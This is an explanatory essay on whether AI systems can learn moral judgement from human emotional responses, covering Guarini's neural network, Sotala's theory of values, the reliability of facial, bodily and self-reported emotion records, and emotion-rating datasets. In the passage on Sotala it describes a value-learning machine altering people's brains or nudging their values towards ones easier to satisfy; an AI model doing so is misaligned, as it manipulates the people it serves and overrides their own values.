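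Graff is more pessimistic. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. A pupil who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 could carry on with 10 or with something bizarre, and he could interpret any rule we give him in bizarre ways too. People mostly agree about how to go on because they share a biology and an upbringing. A teacher who corrects a child can use a certain tone of voice or ask how the child would feel, whereas a machine typically gets only a label such as "wrong". Graff notes that some image-recognition systems will call a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that people would barely notice, and he thinks a moral machine might make equally strange mistakes.

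He accepts that machines have learned to recognise images and produce language, two skills that nobody has reduced to rules. He thinks morality is harder because the relevant information comes through several senses and from memories that people share. This is a real difficulty for a robot on a ward, but it concerns what information the robot has, and feelings alone wouldn't solve it. Väyrynen also argues, in *Shapelessness in Context*, that shapelessness has general causes that aren't specific to evaluation. If he is right, a machine that can handle other shapeless concepts has dealt with part of the problem.

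### Jack, Jill and a small network

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network starts with arbitrary numerical connections and adjusts them until its outputs match the answers in a set of examples, so nobody has to program in a moral rule. In 2006, Graff reports, the philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion by training a network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students. The network extended those intuitions to new examples with some accuracy.

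Guarini later examined what such a network had learned. His Moral Case Classifier processed short descriptions one phrase at a time. In each, either Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. There were six possible motives, such as revenge, and eight possible consequences, such as saving many innocent people. The network was meant to output 1 if the act was permissible and −1 if it was not. It had 24 internal units, and trained better when it received a verdict on each part of a description as well as on the whole. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

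Some of the cases came from a debate about abortion. In 1971 Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up attached to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Most people think it is permissible to disconnect him. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die as permissible when it is done to escape a burden that others have imposed, but to classify killing for that reason as impermissible. The network then classified all 33 test cases of each kind as intended.

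Guarini also tested the network with incomplete descriptions. It classed "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, though it had never been trained on that case. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and specified only that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, the network's output was "permissible". This suggests that it had learned to count killing against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, and to weigh the two. Guarini calls these tendencies *contributory standards*. A feature always counts in the same direction, though its weight can vary.

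The network had also grouped the cases by similarity, although its training data didn't specify which ones were alike. Its internal activity for each case can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space. On the distance measure that Guarini chose, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Thomson's readers may have a similar experience when they judge two acts differently but still feel that the acts are alike.

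These results are awkward for Dancy because, although the network learned without explicit moral principles, as he had hoped, the best description of what it learned looks rather like a set of principles. They also give Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support, since a system with no feelings learned a small moral pattern and applied it to new cases.

The support is limited because Guarini had already picked out everything that mattered. The network never had to infer that Jill acted in revenge, for example, because the description included her motive. The test cases also recombined phrases from a short list, and this regularity may have made the pattern easy to find. Guarini accepts that his findings may not hold for more complex systems. He gives the example of a rape and an enslavement whose descriptions might share no features. Somebody who understands autonomy sees that both violate it,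 but Guarini's network could not have made the connection, and McDowell's outsider would miss this kind of similarity too.

There is also a middle position between Dancy and the generalists. In Guarini (2010), *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a standard is *surveyable* if it is short and simple enough for a person to reason with. A principle that filled a thousand volumes of an encyclopaedia would be no use to a nurse, but a powerful computer might manage it. Perhaps particularists are right that nobody can write down the rules for the ward in a form that people could follow, and wrong that there is no pattern for a machine to learn. (Researchers have since trained far larger models on people's reported feelings, which is a better test than anything Guarini could run.)

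### What unlike events can have in common

Appraisal theory offers an explanation of why events with no obvious physical similarity can evoke the same emotion. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) quotes the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, who point out that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both make someone sad. A new father may feel that he has lost his freedom, and sadness is a response to perceived loss. The same emotion can also arise in situations that nobody has met before. Roseman and Smith suggest that if people ever become able to clone themselves, a man who wants to do so but thinks he has lost the ability will be sad.

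Appraisals include judgments about who or what is responsible for an event, as well as whether it is good or bad. In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and describe how they had understood the situation at the time. Anger, guilt and sadness were all unpleasant, but people tended to hold someone else responsible when they were angry, themselves when they felt guilty, and circumstances when they were sad. Other theorists add appraisals such as how certain the outcome is, whether the person can do anything about it, and whether the event violates a norm. Much of this evidence relies on memory, and people may reconstruct an appraisal afterwards to fit the emotion.

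On the ward, a record of appraisals would distinguish a patient's sadness about his diagnosis from his anger at the announcement, which a scale of unpleasantness can't do. It would also show whether he blames the robot or the nurse who forgot to alert it to the other patients.

Emotions could point to a pattern that is hard to find in physical descriptions. Someone leaves a list of patients' names and illnesses in a lift. A porter entertains his friends in the canteen with a story about a patient who is a judge. A robot reads a diagnosis aloud on the ward. A system that had only video of these events might not connect them. If it also knew that each had provoked indignation on a patient's behalf, it would have a reason to look for what they share, which is that each gave away information that belonged to a patient.

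If people are indignant about the list only because they already think that leaving it there was wrong, a record of their indignation is no more useful to a machine than a survey of which acts they think are wrong. The record would add something only when people react to simpler features, such as another person's carelessness, before they reach a verdict or when they can't reach one. An appraisal can also be mistaken, which matters if emotions are to provide moral knowledge.

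### Sotala's account of human values

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used these ideas to define human values, hoping to help design AI systems that learn people's values and act on them. He thought economists' usual notion of a preference was inadequate because it records what people choose but not why. In one experiment, three-year-olds could win a tray of five treats by pointing at a tray of two. Many understood the rule but still pointed at the five, so they won only two. A machine that relied only on their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

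A record of preferences also gives little help when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let them sue every airline that flew overhead, so Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Sotala suggests that people could accept this because it took away very little that landowners cared about. A machine with only a record of people's preference for unlimited ownership could not have worked that out.

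He turned to *reinforcement learning*, the study of how an agent can learn from experience to obtain as much reward as possible. *Reward* is what the agent receives at a given moment. *Value* is the total reward it can expect from a situation onwards, given how it will behave, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here s is the situation, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a rat gets a reward of 10 for pressing a lever at the end of a corridor, and γ is 0.9. If there are no other rewards, being at the lever has a value of 10, being one step away has a value of 9, and being two steps away has a value of 8.1, so the corridor has value even though the rat gets no reward there.

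An agent cannot learn the value of every situation separately, so it needs to treat similar ones alike. Sotala suggests that it can do this with concepts. If several situations lead to the same reward, the agent should develop a concept that covers them, however different they look. He cites DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system, which represented *Space Invaders* screens as similar when they had similar value, even if they looked different. This is a helpful illustration but weak evidence about people, because any system trained to predict value would be expected to do some grouping of this kind.

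Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which we have previously received rewards, so that we come to value those situations for their own sake. The rewards include food, the absence of pain and the pleasantness of emotions. Emotions can reward us for getting into good situations and indicate which ones to treat as alike, because appraisals pick out situations that mattered in our evolutionary past. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of this value as an *affective gloss*, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to the concept. A nurse who has seen several patients cringe may come to find the thought of discussing results on a ward unpleasant in itself.

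The gloss has to depend on context, or it would be no better than a crude rule. Sotala cites rats, which normally dislike very salty water but enjoy it when their bodies are short of salt. Similarly, a familiar route home that is pleasant by day may frighten someone walking it alone at night. The feeling can also spread, as value does in reinforcement learning. Someone who fears snakes may refuse to visit the zoo, and then become anxious about any conversation that could lead to an invitation. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from such feelings, because the anxiety has spread to situations that contain no danger.

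Affect may not include everything the brain values, because wanting and liking can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that they depend on different brain processes, and that it is possible to suppress one without the other. An addict can crave a drug he no longer enjoys. Sotala focused on liking because he thought that what we want without liking is closer to a compulsion than to a value, but he called this a preliminary conjecture. It doesn't suit morality very well, since a nurse may stay late to explain a diagnosis properly, and value doing so, without liking any part of it.

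To use the theory, a machine would first work out what a particular person finds rewarding, then map his concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how he would rank different outcomes. If it was unsure about a new situation, it would estimate how rewarding he would find living in it and how much he would come to value it. Sotala recognised that a machine might alter people's brains to make them feel rewarded, so he proposed that it first check whether their existing values would approve. But he also suggested that it might nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values allowed this. A hospital, for example, might find it cheaper to get patients used to being overheard than to build private rooms.

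Sotala admitted that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and did not explain why people act against their own considered desires. It would also not have predicted that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. In related work, Julia Haas of DeepMind argues that the mind attaches value to abstract ideas such as justice, as well as to things like food, and uses these values to decide what to attend to, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*. This fits Little's observation that people notice more when they care. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that a machine with prior information about the emotions humans share with other mammals could learn our values from fewer examples, though they did not test this.

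Sotala's account is plausible as a theory of what people value, but less useful as a theory of what is right. A person can be rewarded for cruelty, particularly if his friends admire it, and the idea of tormenting a weaker colleague may then become pleasant to him. The account also leaves open how far the machine must itself have the reactions it learns about. Suppose the hospital fits each bed with a lamp that turns amber when the patient has an infectious disease. The robot's privacy rule covers only reading aloud, so it switches on the lamps. A nurse who minds on the patients' behalf may see at once that the lamps reveal to the whole ward what the robot was forbidden to say. Little would expect a machine without feelings to need reactions like hers before it could see this, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument suggests that it could work this out from earlier cases. Guarini's network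 certainly couldn't have, but a machine that had learned why people objected to the announcements, the list in the lift and the porter's story might.

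## How far can a record of an emotional response be trusted?

The nurse frowns when she notices what the amber lamps reveal. If the hospital wants a machine to learn from her reaction, it has to record that reaction somehow. It could ask her to fill in a questionnaire, film her face, measure her pulse, or (with her permission) keep the message she sends her husband about it that evening. These are all affective records, and each leaves out something different.

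### Four ways to store a frown

A machine needs to know what the nurse was frowning at to learn from the frown that the lamps are wrong. It also needs to know whether she was indignant or merely annoyed, and what caused the feeling, because a nurse with a headache might frown at any bright light. The strength of the feeling is the easiest of these to record and probably the least useful.

| Record | What the emotion is about | What caused it | How strong it is | Whether it is a moral emotion |
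|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes, if the form asks | Only causes the person has noticed | Yes, but people use scales differently | Yes, if the form offers the right words |
| Face and voice | Rarely | Rarely | Partly, since people hide and exaggerate | Poorly |
| Bodily measurement | No, except for where someone is looking | No | Arousal only, whatever its source | No |
| Written words | Often | The writer's own explanation | Loosely | Often, if the writer mentions a wrong |

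Only self-report can cover every column, which is one reason researchers use it to check the other records, but its quality depends on when people give it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two collections of recorded speech. In one, people talked about themselves and rated their feelings straight afterwards. In the other, people acted out conversations and rated their feelings after watching the recordings. The researchers scored how well these ratings matched other people's, with 1 meaning a match and 0 meaning no relationship. For pleasantness, the score was 0.30 for speakers who rated themselves immediately and 0.78 for those who watched themselves first. For arousal, the scores were −0.04 and 0.56. Acted emotion may be easier to hear, but El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably mattered too. Somebody who watches herself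 on film is partly in the position of an observer, so her report may describe how she looked.

People also use scales differently. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), people watched short videos and reported their feelings in English or Japanese. After correction for variation within each group, the two groups' reports of amusement, fear and sadness correlated at above 0.9. The simplest scales translated worst. Ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.74, and ratings of arousal did not correlate at all. This is another reason to ask the nurse whether she is angry or sad as well as how unpleasant she feels.

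### What a face gives away

Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, so that a scowl means anger and a pout means sadness. Companies have built products on this belief. Microsoft once offered software that promised to detect eight emotions, including contempt, from video of a face. (It retired the feature in 2022.)

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face (*reliability*) and whether people make that face only when they feel that emotion (*specificity*). A machine that infers anger from a scowl needs specificity in particular.

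Facial expressions are not a reliable sign of emotion. A meta-analysis of 47 studies, with 3,599 participants, found that people made the expected face about 19% of the time when they had the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion was .32. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a later update that covers 76 studies and gives almost the same figures, 22% and .31.

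Most of the studies did not report how often people made the face without the emotion, so little is known about specificity, which could easily be poor. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 visitors are angry and that 20 of them scowl, roughly the proportion expected from the meta-analysis. If only 5% of the other 900 scowl for some other reason, such as trying to read a sign, that adds 45 scowls. A camera that labelled every scowl as anger would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the scowls and would miss 80 of the 100 angry visitors.

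People also make facial expressions for an audience. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 smiled in the way that supposedly indicates real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time. Preschool children who unwrapped a broken pair of sunglasses in front of a smiling stranger forced themselves to smile and say thank you. A patient may well do the same when the robot has just announced a diagnosis.

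Barrett and colleagues think that what a facial movement means depends on the situation, the person and the culture, and that commercial software detects movements, not emotions.

In 2023, Zachary Witkower and colleagues replied that emotions do reliably occur together with the predicted facial expressions. The dispute is partly about what counts as reliable. A correlation of .32 is respectable in psychology, and Barrett and colleagues agree that the link is stronger than chance. But it is much too weak for a robot that has to decide whether a particular patient is upset.

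The other reply, from Cowen and colleagues, is that researchers have been looking for the wrong thing, because people express many more than six emotions, in ways too varied for a list of fixed poses. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 videos, and used human raters and software to describe the faces. They could predict how a video made Americans feel on average from a single American's face with a correlation of only 0.26, and the equivalent figure for a single Japanese person's face was 0.14. When they averaged many people's faces and corrected for the limited number of recordings, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

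The averages are impressive, and they suggest that a hospital with film of many visitors' reactions to the same announcement could estimate how it makes people feel. They don't help much with one patient. The participants had also received instructions to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, which people on a ward don't usually do. (The lead author works at Hume AI, a company that sells software for interpreting expressions, though the results for individuals are hardly flattering to such products.)

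*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* had people in six countries copy facial expressions and say what their own faces meant. It found 28 distinct kinds of expression, whose meanings were 63% the same across the countries. This is good evidence that people share a vocabulary of expressions, but it doesn't show how often people who have a feeling make the matching expression.

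### Pulse, sweat and brain scans

A racing heart is harder to fake than a smile, but Barrett and colleagues point out that changes in heart rate and skin conductance do not consistently distinguish one emotion from another. Researchers who want to check whether someone's expression matches their feeling therefore normally have to ask the person. If the nurse's pulse rises as she looks at the lamps, she may be indignant or frightened, or she may have just climbed the stairs.

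Brain scans seem to contain more information. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they watched the same 2,185 videos, and could predict dozens of emotions from the patterns of brain activity. That counts against the idea that particular emotions leave no trace in the body, but nurses can't be scanned this way while they do their rounds.

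Eye-tracking is more practical, and it also records what someone is looking at, which is a clue to what their emotion is about. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) used gaze and personality to predict how people responded to acted expressions. Its models were better at predicting which emotion viewers thought the actor was showing than which emotion the viewers felt themselves.

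### What recognition systems learn to recognise

Current systems have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because observers labelled most of their training data. El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had labelled, then tested them on speakers who had rated their own feelings. A model that used the sound of the voice predicted observers' ratings of the speakers' arousal fairly well, with a score of 0.48, but scored only 0.03 on the speakers' own ratings. Models that used the words did a little better at predicting how pleasant the speakers' feelings were, scoring about 0.3.

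The results improved when people talked about something that mattered to them personally. For the most significant material, a language model's predictions of pleasantness scored as high as 0.8. This is encouraging because people are often indignant about things that matter to them. But the same model was also used to classify the material by significance, so researchers should repeat the study with human judgements of significance.

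Words written at the time avoid some of these problems, because the nurse's message to her husband will probably mention the lamps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models generally did better than the people. Newer models may do better still, but they can't recover a feeling that the writer left out. Similarly, in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), annotators read some customer-service messages as neutral although the writers said they had been annoyed.

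Moral emotions may be particularly hard for machines to recognise, because several of them are rare in the data. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested models on videos of people's faces. A classifier built for the purpose scored 0.70 out of 1 for happiness but only 0.18 for contempt. General-purpose models that accept both images and text did worse overall, and scored higher on emotions whose names appear more often in books (correlations of about .8). Shuffling the video frames hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests they made little use of how an expression changes. The general-purpose models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the results may already be too pessimistic. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the scoring method can move such models from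 below to above the level at which experts agree with one another about subtle facial emotions.

Even a model that outperforms the experts may be poor at detecting what people feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that most research on "recognising" emotions has used posed photographs. A person posing need not feel anything, so these studies can measure only whether viewers agree about what the face looks like. Two-thirds of the studies of face perception published between 2000 and 2020 took their photographs from four sources, which leave out cues such as tears and blushing. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) lists collections of recorded speech, some made by actors, some taken from podcasts and one from television dialogue. A model that scores well on one of these collections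 may not do as well on a ward.

### What people think they would feel

Asking people how they would feel in a situation is much easier than putting them in it, but their predictions are often wrong. In 2001, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions. The women mostly expected to be angry and to object. When the researchers staged such interviews, the women who went through them were more often afraid than angry, and none refused to answer.

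People may also expect to care about a wrong more than they do. Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009) had a white actor make a racist remark about a black actor who had just left the room. Participants who only imagined the incident, or watched it on video, expected to be very upset and to avoid the man who made the remark. Those in the room were much less upset, and often chose him as a partner for the next task.

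Other studies find that people overestimate how long or how strongly an event will affect them, although Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the way researchers phrase their questions makes this error look larger than it is. Someone asked how she will feel about losing a job is likely to think about the loss. If she is asked months later how she feels in general, she may be thinking about something else.

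Imagined reactions are therefore a poor substitute for real ones when a machine has to predict what people will feel. It is less clear whether they are worse evidence of right and wrong. The people who imagined hearing the racist remark wrongly predicted that they would be appalled, but the remark was appalling, and in that respect their imagined feelings fitted it better than the real participants' feelings did. Perhaps the awkwardness of the situation distracted the people in the room. But the women who imagined the interview overlooked how frightening it is to be harassed by someone with power over you, which is a morally important part of the wrong. A dataset that recorded which reactions were real and which were imagined would at least let researchers compare them.

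### Thirteen judges

A common answer to unreliable records is to collect more of them. This works well for some mistakes and badly for others. Suppose that 13 people watch a film of the robot making an announcement, and each decides, from how they feel about it, whether it wronged anybody. Each person has the same chance *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least seven of them are, and the probability of that is

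P = the sum, for k = 7 to 13, of C(13, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹³⁻ᵏ

where C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 13. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. The occasional headache or bad mood hardly matters, because it is unlikely to affect seven people at once. Now suppose that the film shows a patient from a group that the judges have all grown up to despise, and that this makes each of them right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right only 23% of the time.

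| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 13 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that adding jurors makes a jury's majority more accurate if each juror is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

A real dataset would probably contain both kinds of case. If prejudice affects one film in ten, a single judge is right about 76% of the time overall, and the majority view of 13 judges is right about 92% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the overall figures would miss that taking the majority reduced accuracy for the despised patients from 40% to 23%.

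Agreement between judges doesn't reveal the problem either. Two judges who are each right 20% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 80% of the time. Something like this seems to happen in practice. El-Tawil and colleagues note that observers consistently agree with one another more than with the speaker. The language models that Li and colleagues tested generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five face-reading models on photographs of children posing emotions. On average, the models labelled 56% of the frightened faces as surprised and 38% as frightened. Since all five tended to make the same mistake, a vote among them would not have corrected it.

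For those photographs, researchers know which emotion the child was asked to pose, and for the speech recordings they have the speaker's own report. Nobody has a comparable record for checking whether the robot did wrong.

### Whose feelings, and how to combine them

One way to reduce shared bias is to collect responses from people who are unlikely to share it. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes how critics in the 2010s began to doubt that facial expressions are universal, because early studies had sampled so few cultures. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. In one study of how people *interpret* faces, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly expresses fear as threatening or angry.

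Newer collections are larger but still uneven. Cowen and colleagues had 1,332 participants who answered in English and 61 who answered in Japanese. Li and colleagues tried to include non-binary and Hispanic participants but could not recruit enough. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* found that the models were less accurate for South Asian children than for white or black children, but the set included only ten South Asian children. A hospital would have similar trouble, because the patients who depend most on its staff are often too ill or confused to answer a questionnaire.

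Groups can differ for reasons that call for different remedies. Sometimes they have similar feelings but express them differently. Cowen and colleagues found that many expressions were less intense in Japan, and adjusting for this greatly improved their predictions across countries. Without the adjustment, a robot trained on Americans might classify a distressed Japanese patient as fairly calm. Li and colleagues found that annotators recognised a writer's emotions somewhat better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race than when they differed on at least two of these.

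At other times, the same act means different things to different groups. In some places, families expect to hear a serious diagnosis before the patient does, and in others this would betray the patient. Adjusting for how intensely people express themselves would not help the robot, because it needs to know what this patient and his family expect. Finally, one group may be prejudiced, and its feelings then need correcting. A machine can't identify that group just by noticing that its responses are unusual, because the unusual group may be the only one that has noticed a wrong.

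An average rating doesn't show how much people disagree or why. If ten people each rate an announcement 5 out of 9 for unpleasantness, the average is 5. The average is also 5 if five people rate the announcement 1 and the other five, who have all had embarrassing illnesses, rate it 9. Storing every rating would preserve the disagreement, and storing who gave each one would help to explain it.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, propose a way to keep such differences and still reach a single answer. People first agree on a list of measurable features that could matter, including emotional and cultural ones. Each person then weights each feature, and the machine adds up everyone's scores for an action. Society updates the result regularly, much as it holds elections. To check the machine's plans, people could also experience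 simulations of possible futures while someone measures how pleasant each moment feels to them and adds up the measurements across the group.

The first part of the proposal accounts for differences between people until the final step, which adds up their pleasant and unpleasant feelings. This allows a crowd to outweigh a victim. If ten visitors find the announcement mildly amusing (+1 each) and the patient is mortified (−8), the total is +2. Weighting the patient's feelings more heavily would fix this case, but someone would have to choose the weights on moral grounds.

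It therefore seems best to store individual responses, along with each person's role in the situation, and combine them later, because researchers can't recover individual responses from an average. The drawback is that a detailed record of how a patient felt about the exposure of his illness is itself confidential, and the hospital could expose it.

### Could people's doubts filter the data?

Hutton argues that people can filter out many of their own unfitting emotions. If so, a questionnaire could also ask people whether they have any doubts about each reaction, and why. The nurse might write that she was indignant about the lamps but had slept badly. Researchers could then give her response less weight.

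They could also test whether such doubts are useful without deciding which judgments are right. Suppose they had a random half of the raters judge a set of cases while a pneumatic drill ran outside. The drill has nothing to do with the cases, so any extra anger in that half would be error. If removing the responses that people doubted also removed the extra anger, doubts would be a good way to filter out this kind of error.

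Shared prejudice would be a harder problem, as it is for Hutton. In 2008, Asher Koriat found that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions depended on how common the answer was. On questions that most people got wrong, those who gave the wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who gave the right one. If moral feelings work the same way, filtering out the responses people felt unsure about would remove some of the best ones.

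Deleting doubted responses could also change whose feelings count. Suppose that 50 consultants and 50 patients each object to something on the wards. The consultants are used to being heard and doubt 10% of their objections, whereas the patients worry about making a fuss and doubt 40%. Deleting the doubted objections would leave 45 from consultants and 30 from patients, so the patients' share would fall from 50% to 40% even if their objections were just as sound. It would be better to store the doubt and the reason for it beside the response. "I slept badly" is a reason to discount the nurse's anger, but "nobody else seemed to mind" is a weak one.

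### What European law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. Under guidelines that the European Commission published that month, it doesn't cover the analysis of written text, and the exceptions are narrow. For example, an employer can't use the medical exception to monitor staff for burnout. Emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

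The hospital could therefore ask its nurse how she felt about the lamps, subject to the usual rules on personal data, but it could not use a camera to infer her indignation from her frown. Under the guidelines, the workplace ban protects staff but not customers, so using a camera to infer patients' emotions from their expressions might be lawful.

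## What happens when a machine is trained on people's reported feelings?

A hospital that asked its staff and visitors how they felt might collect a few hundred answers a year. A model that has to cope with unfamiliar situations usually needs many thousands. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, got them by paying people to watch videos from the internet and report their feelings. They reasoned that emotions evaluate events in relation to people's goals, so a machine that could predict emotions would have learned something about what people value. Watching habits are a worse guide, because someone can spend a whole evening on videos that make her angry or envious. (Sotala had made a similar complaint about preferences.)

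### Sixty thousand silent videos

The first of their two datasets contains 61,046 video clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging 14 seconds each. About 13 people watched each clip, picked the emotions they felt from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. The researchers removed the sound so that people would react to the events in a clip rather than to its soundtrack. They also kept the whole spread of answers for each clip. One clip, for example, amused 79% of its viewers but made 14% feel awkward and 7% feel pain on somebody else's behalf.

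The list suits entertainment better than morality. It includes awe, nostalgia and craving, but not guilt, indignation, contempt or gratitude. The closest to indignation is anger, which the instructions defined as a strong feeling about something that you think is "bad and unfair". A viewer who follows this definition has to decide that something is unfair before she reports anger, so some anger labels may be closer to judgments than to raw feelings. Viewers also weren't asked what their emotions were about. If a clip showed the robot announcing a diagnosis, a viewer might be angry with the robot or with the person filming it.

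The second dataset records comparisons between pairs of clips, using 26,670 of the same clips. Nine people chose the more pleasant clip in each pair, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. The instructions first asked raters which clip they thought *other* raters would find more pleasant, so a model trained on the answers learns partly from people's guesses about one another's feelings.

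### How a model learns from comparisons

People use rating scales differently, but they can usually say which of two clips they would rather watch. A *ranking loss* turns these choices into scores. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model has done on an example, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller.

Suppose the raters agreed that a clip of a sleeping puppy is more pleasant than one of a man falling off a ladder. Nobody tells the model what score either clip should have. It starts with arbitrary scores, say 1 for the puppy and 2 for the ladder. The training program subtracts the score of the less pleasant clip from the score of the more pleasant one, which gives a gap *d* of −1, and converts the gap into a probability that the puppy is more pleasant:

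p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

With a gap of −1, *p* is 27%. The loss is −ln *p*, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the choice people made. The program then adjusts the model so that the puppy's score rises a little and the ladder's falls.

| Puppy's score | Ladder's score | Gap | Probability that the puppy is more pleasant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
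| 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Widening a gap between two clips' scores that is already large hardly reduces the loss, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. After training on thousands of comparisons, the model can score clips that nobody has compared.

The training loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every loss unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. A model trained this way might learn to rank the robot's announcement on the ward below the same conversation in a private room. But the scores don't mark where pleasant becomes unpleasant, let alone where acceptable becomes wrong, so somebody has to decide that.

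### What the video models could predict

| Test | Best model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model's strongest predicted emotion is among the viewers' top three | 68.9% | 35.7% for always guessing amusement |
| The model picks the more pleasant of two clips | 86.7% | 50% by chance |
| The model puts a list of three or four clips in the right order | 44.6% | 17% by chance |

These were good results for 2022, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers had first trained the pleasantness model to recognise human actions in a separate collection of videos. Without this earlier training, it picked the right clip only 63.4% of the time. So much of the difficulty in predicting how people will feel about an event seems to be working out what is happening.

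Mazeika and colleagues also tried to predict which clip was more pleasant from viewers' reported emotions, without using the video. Joy alone gave 51% accuracy, barely better than chance, while all 27 emotions together gave 89.6%. They concluded that the presence of positive emotion is not enough to predict finer differences in pleasantness. That may be too strong, since joy is only one positive emotion and a clip can be pleasant because it is calming or funny. They had also chosen many of the pairs because the two clips' reported emotions were very different, which probably made the full list look more useful.

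Nobody asked the viewers whether anyone in the clips had done wrong. If a viewer laughs at a cruel prank, the data include the viewer's amusement but not the victim's feelings. The accuracy on pairs also covers only easy cases, because the researchers discarded every pair that divided the raters. If five people found it more pleasant to watch a doctor tell the family first and four preferred to see her tell the patient first, that pair would be discarded and the model would never learn that people disagreed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that their raters came mostly from the United States and that the data can't show how reactions vary with culture or personality. They discouraged using the datasets in real products.

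They did suggest that heart monitors and *EEG*, which records electrical activity through the scalp, might make up for unreliable self-reports. These measurements are still limited for moral purposes. In the pilot study *Decoding moral judgement from text* (2024), EEG recordings distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones but not morally congruent words from incongruent ones.

### Pleasant for whom?

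The video work grew out of earlier work with text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. For the part on well-being, people wrote roughly 23,000 pairs of short scenarios and ranked the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For instance, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it on your wedding day. Other people then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded pairs on which people substantially disagreed.

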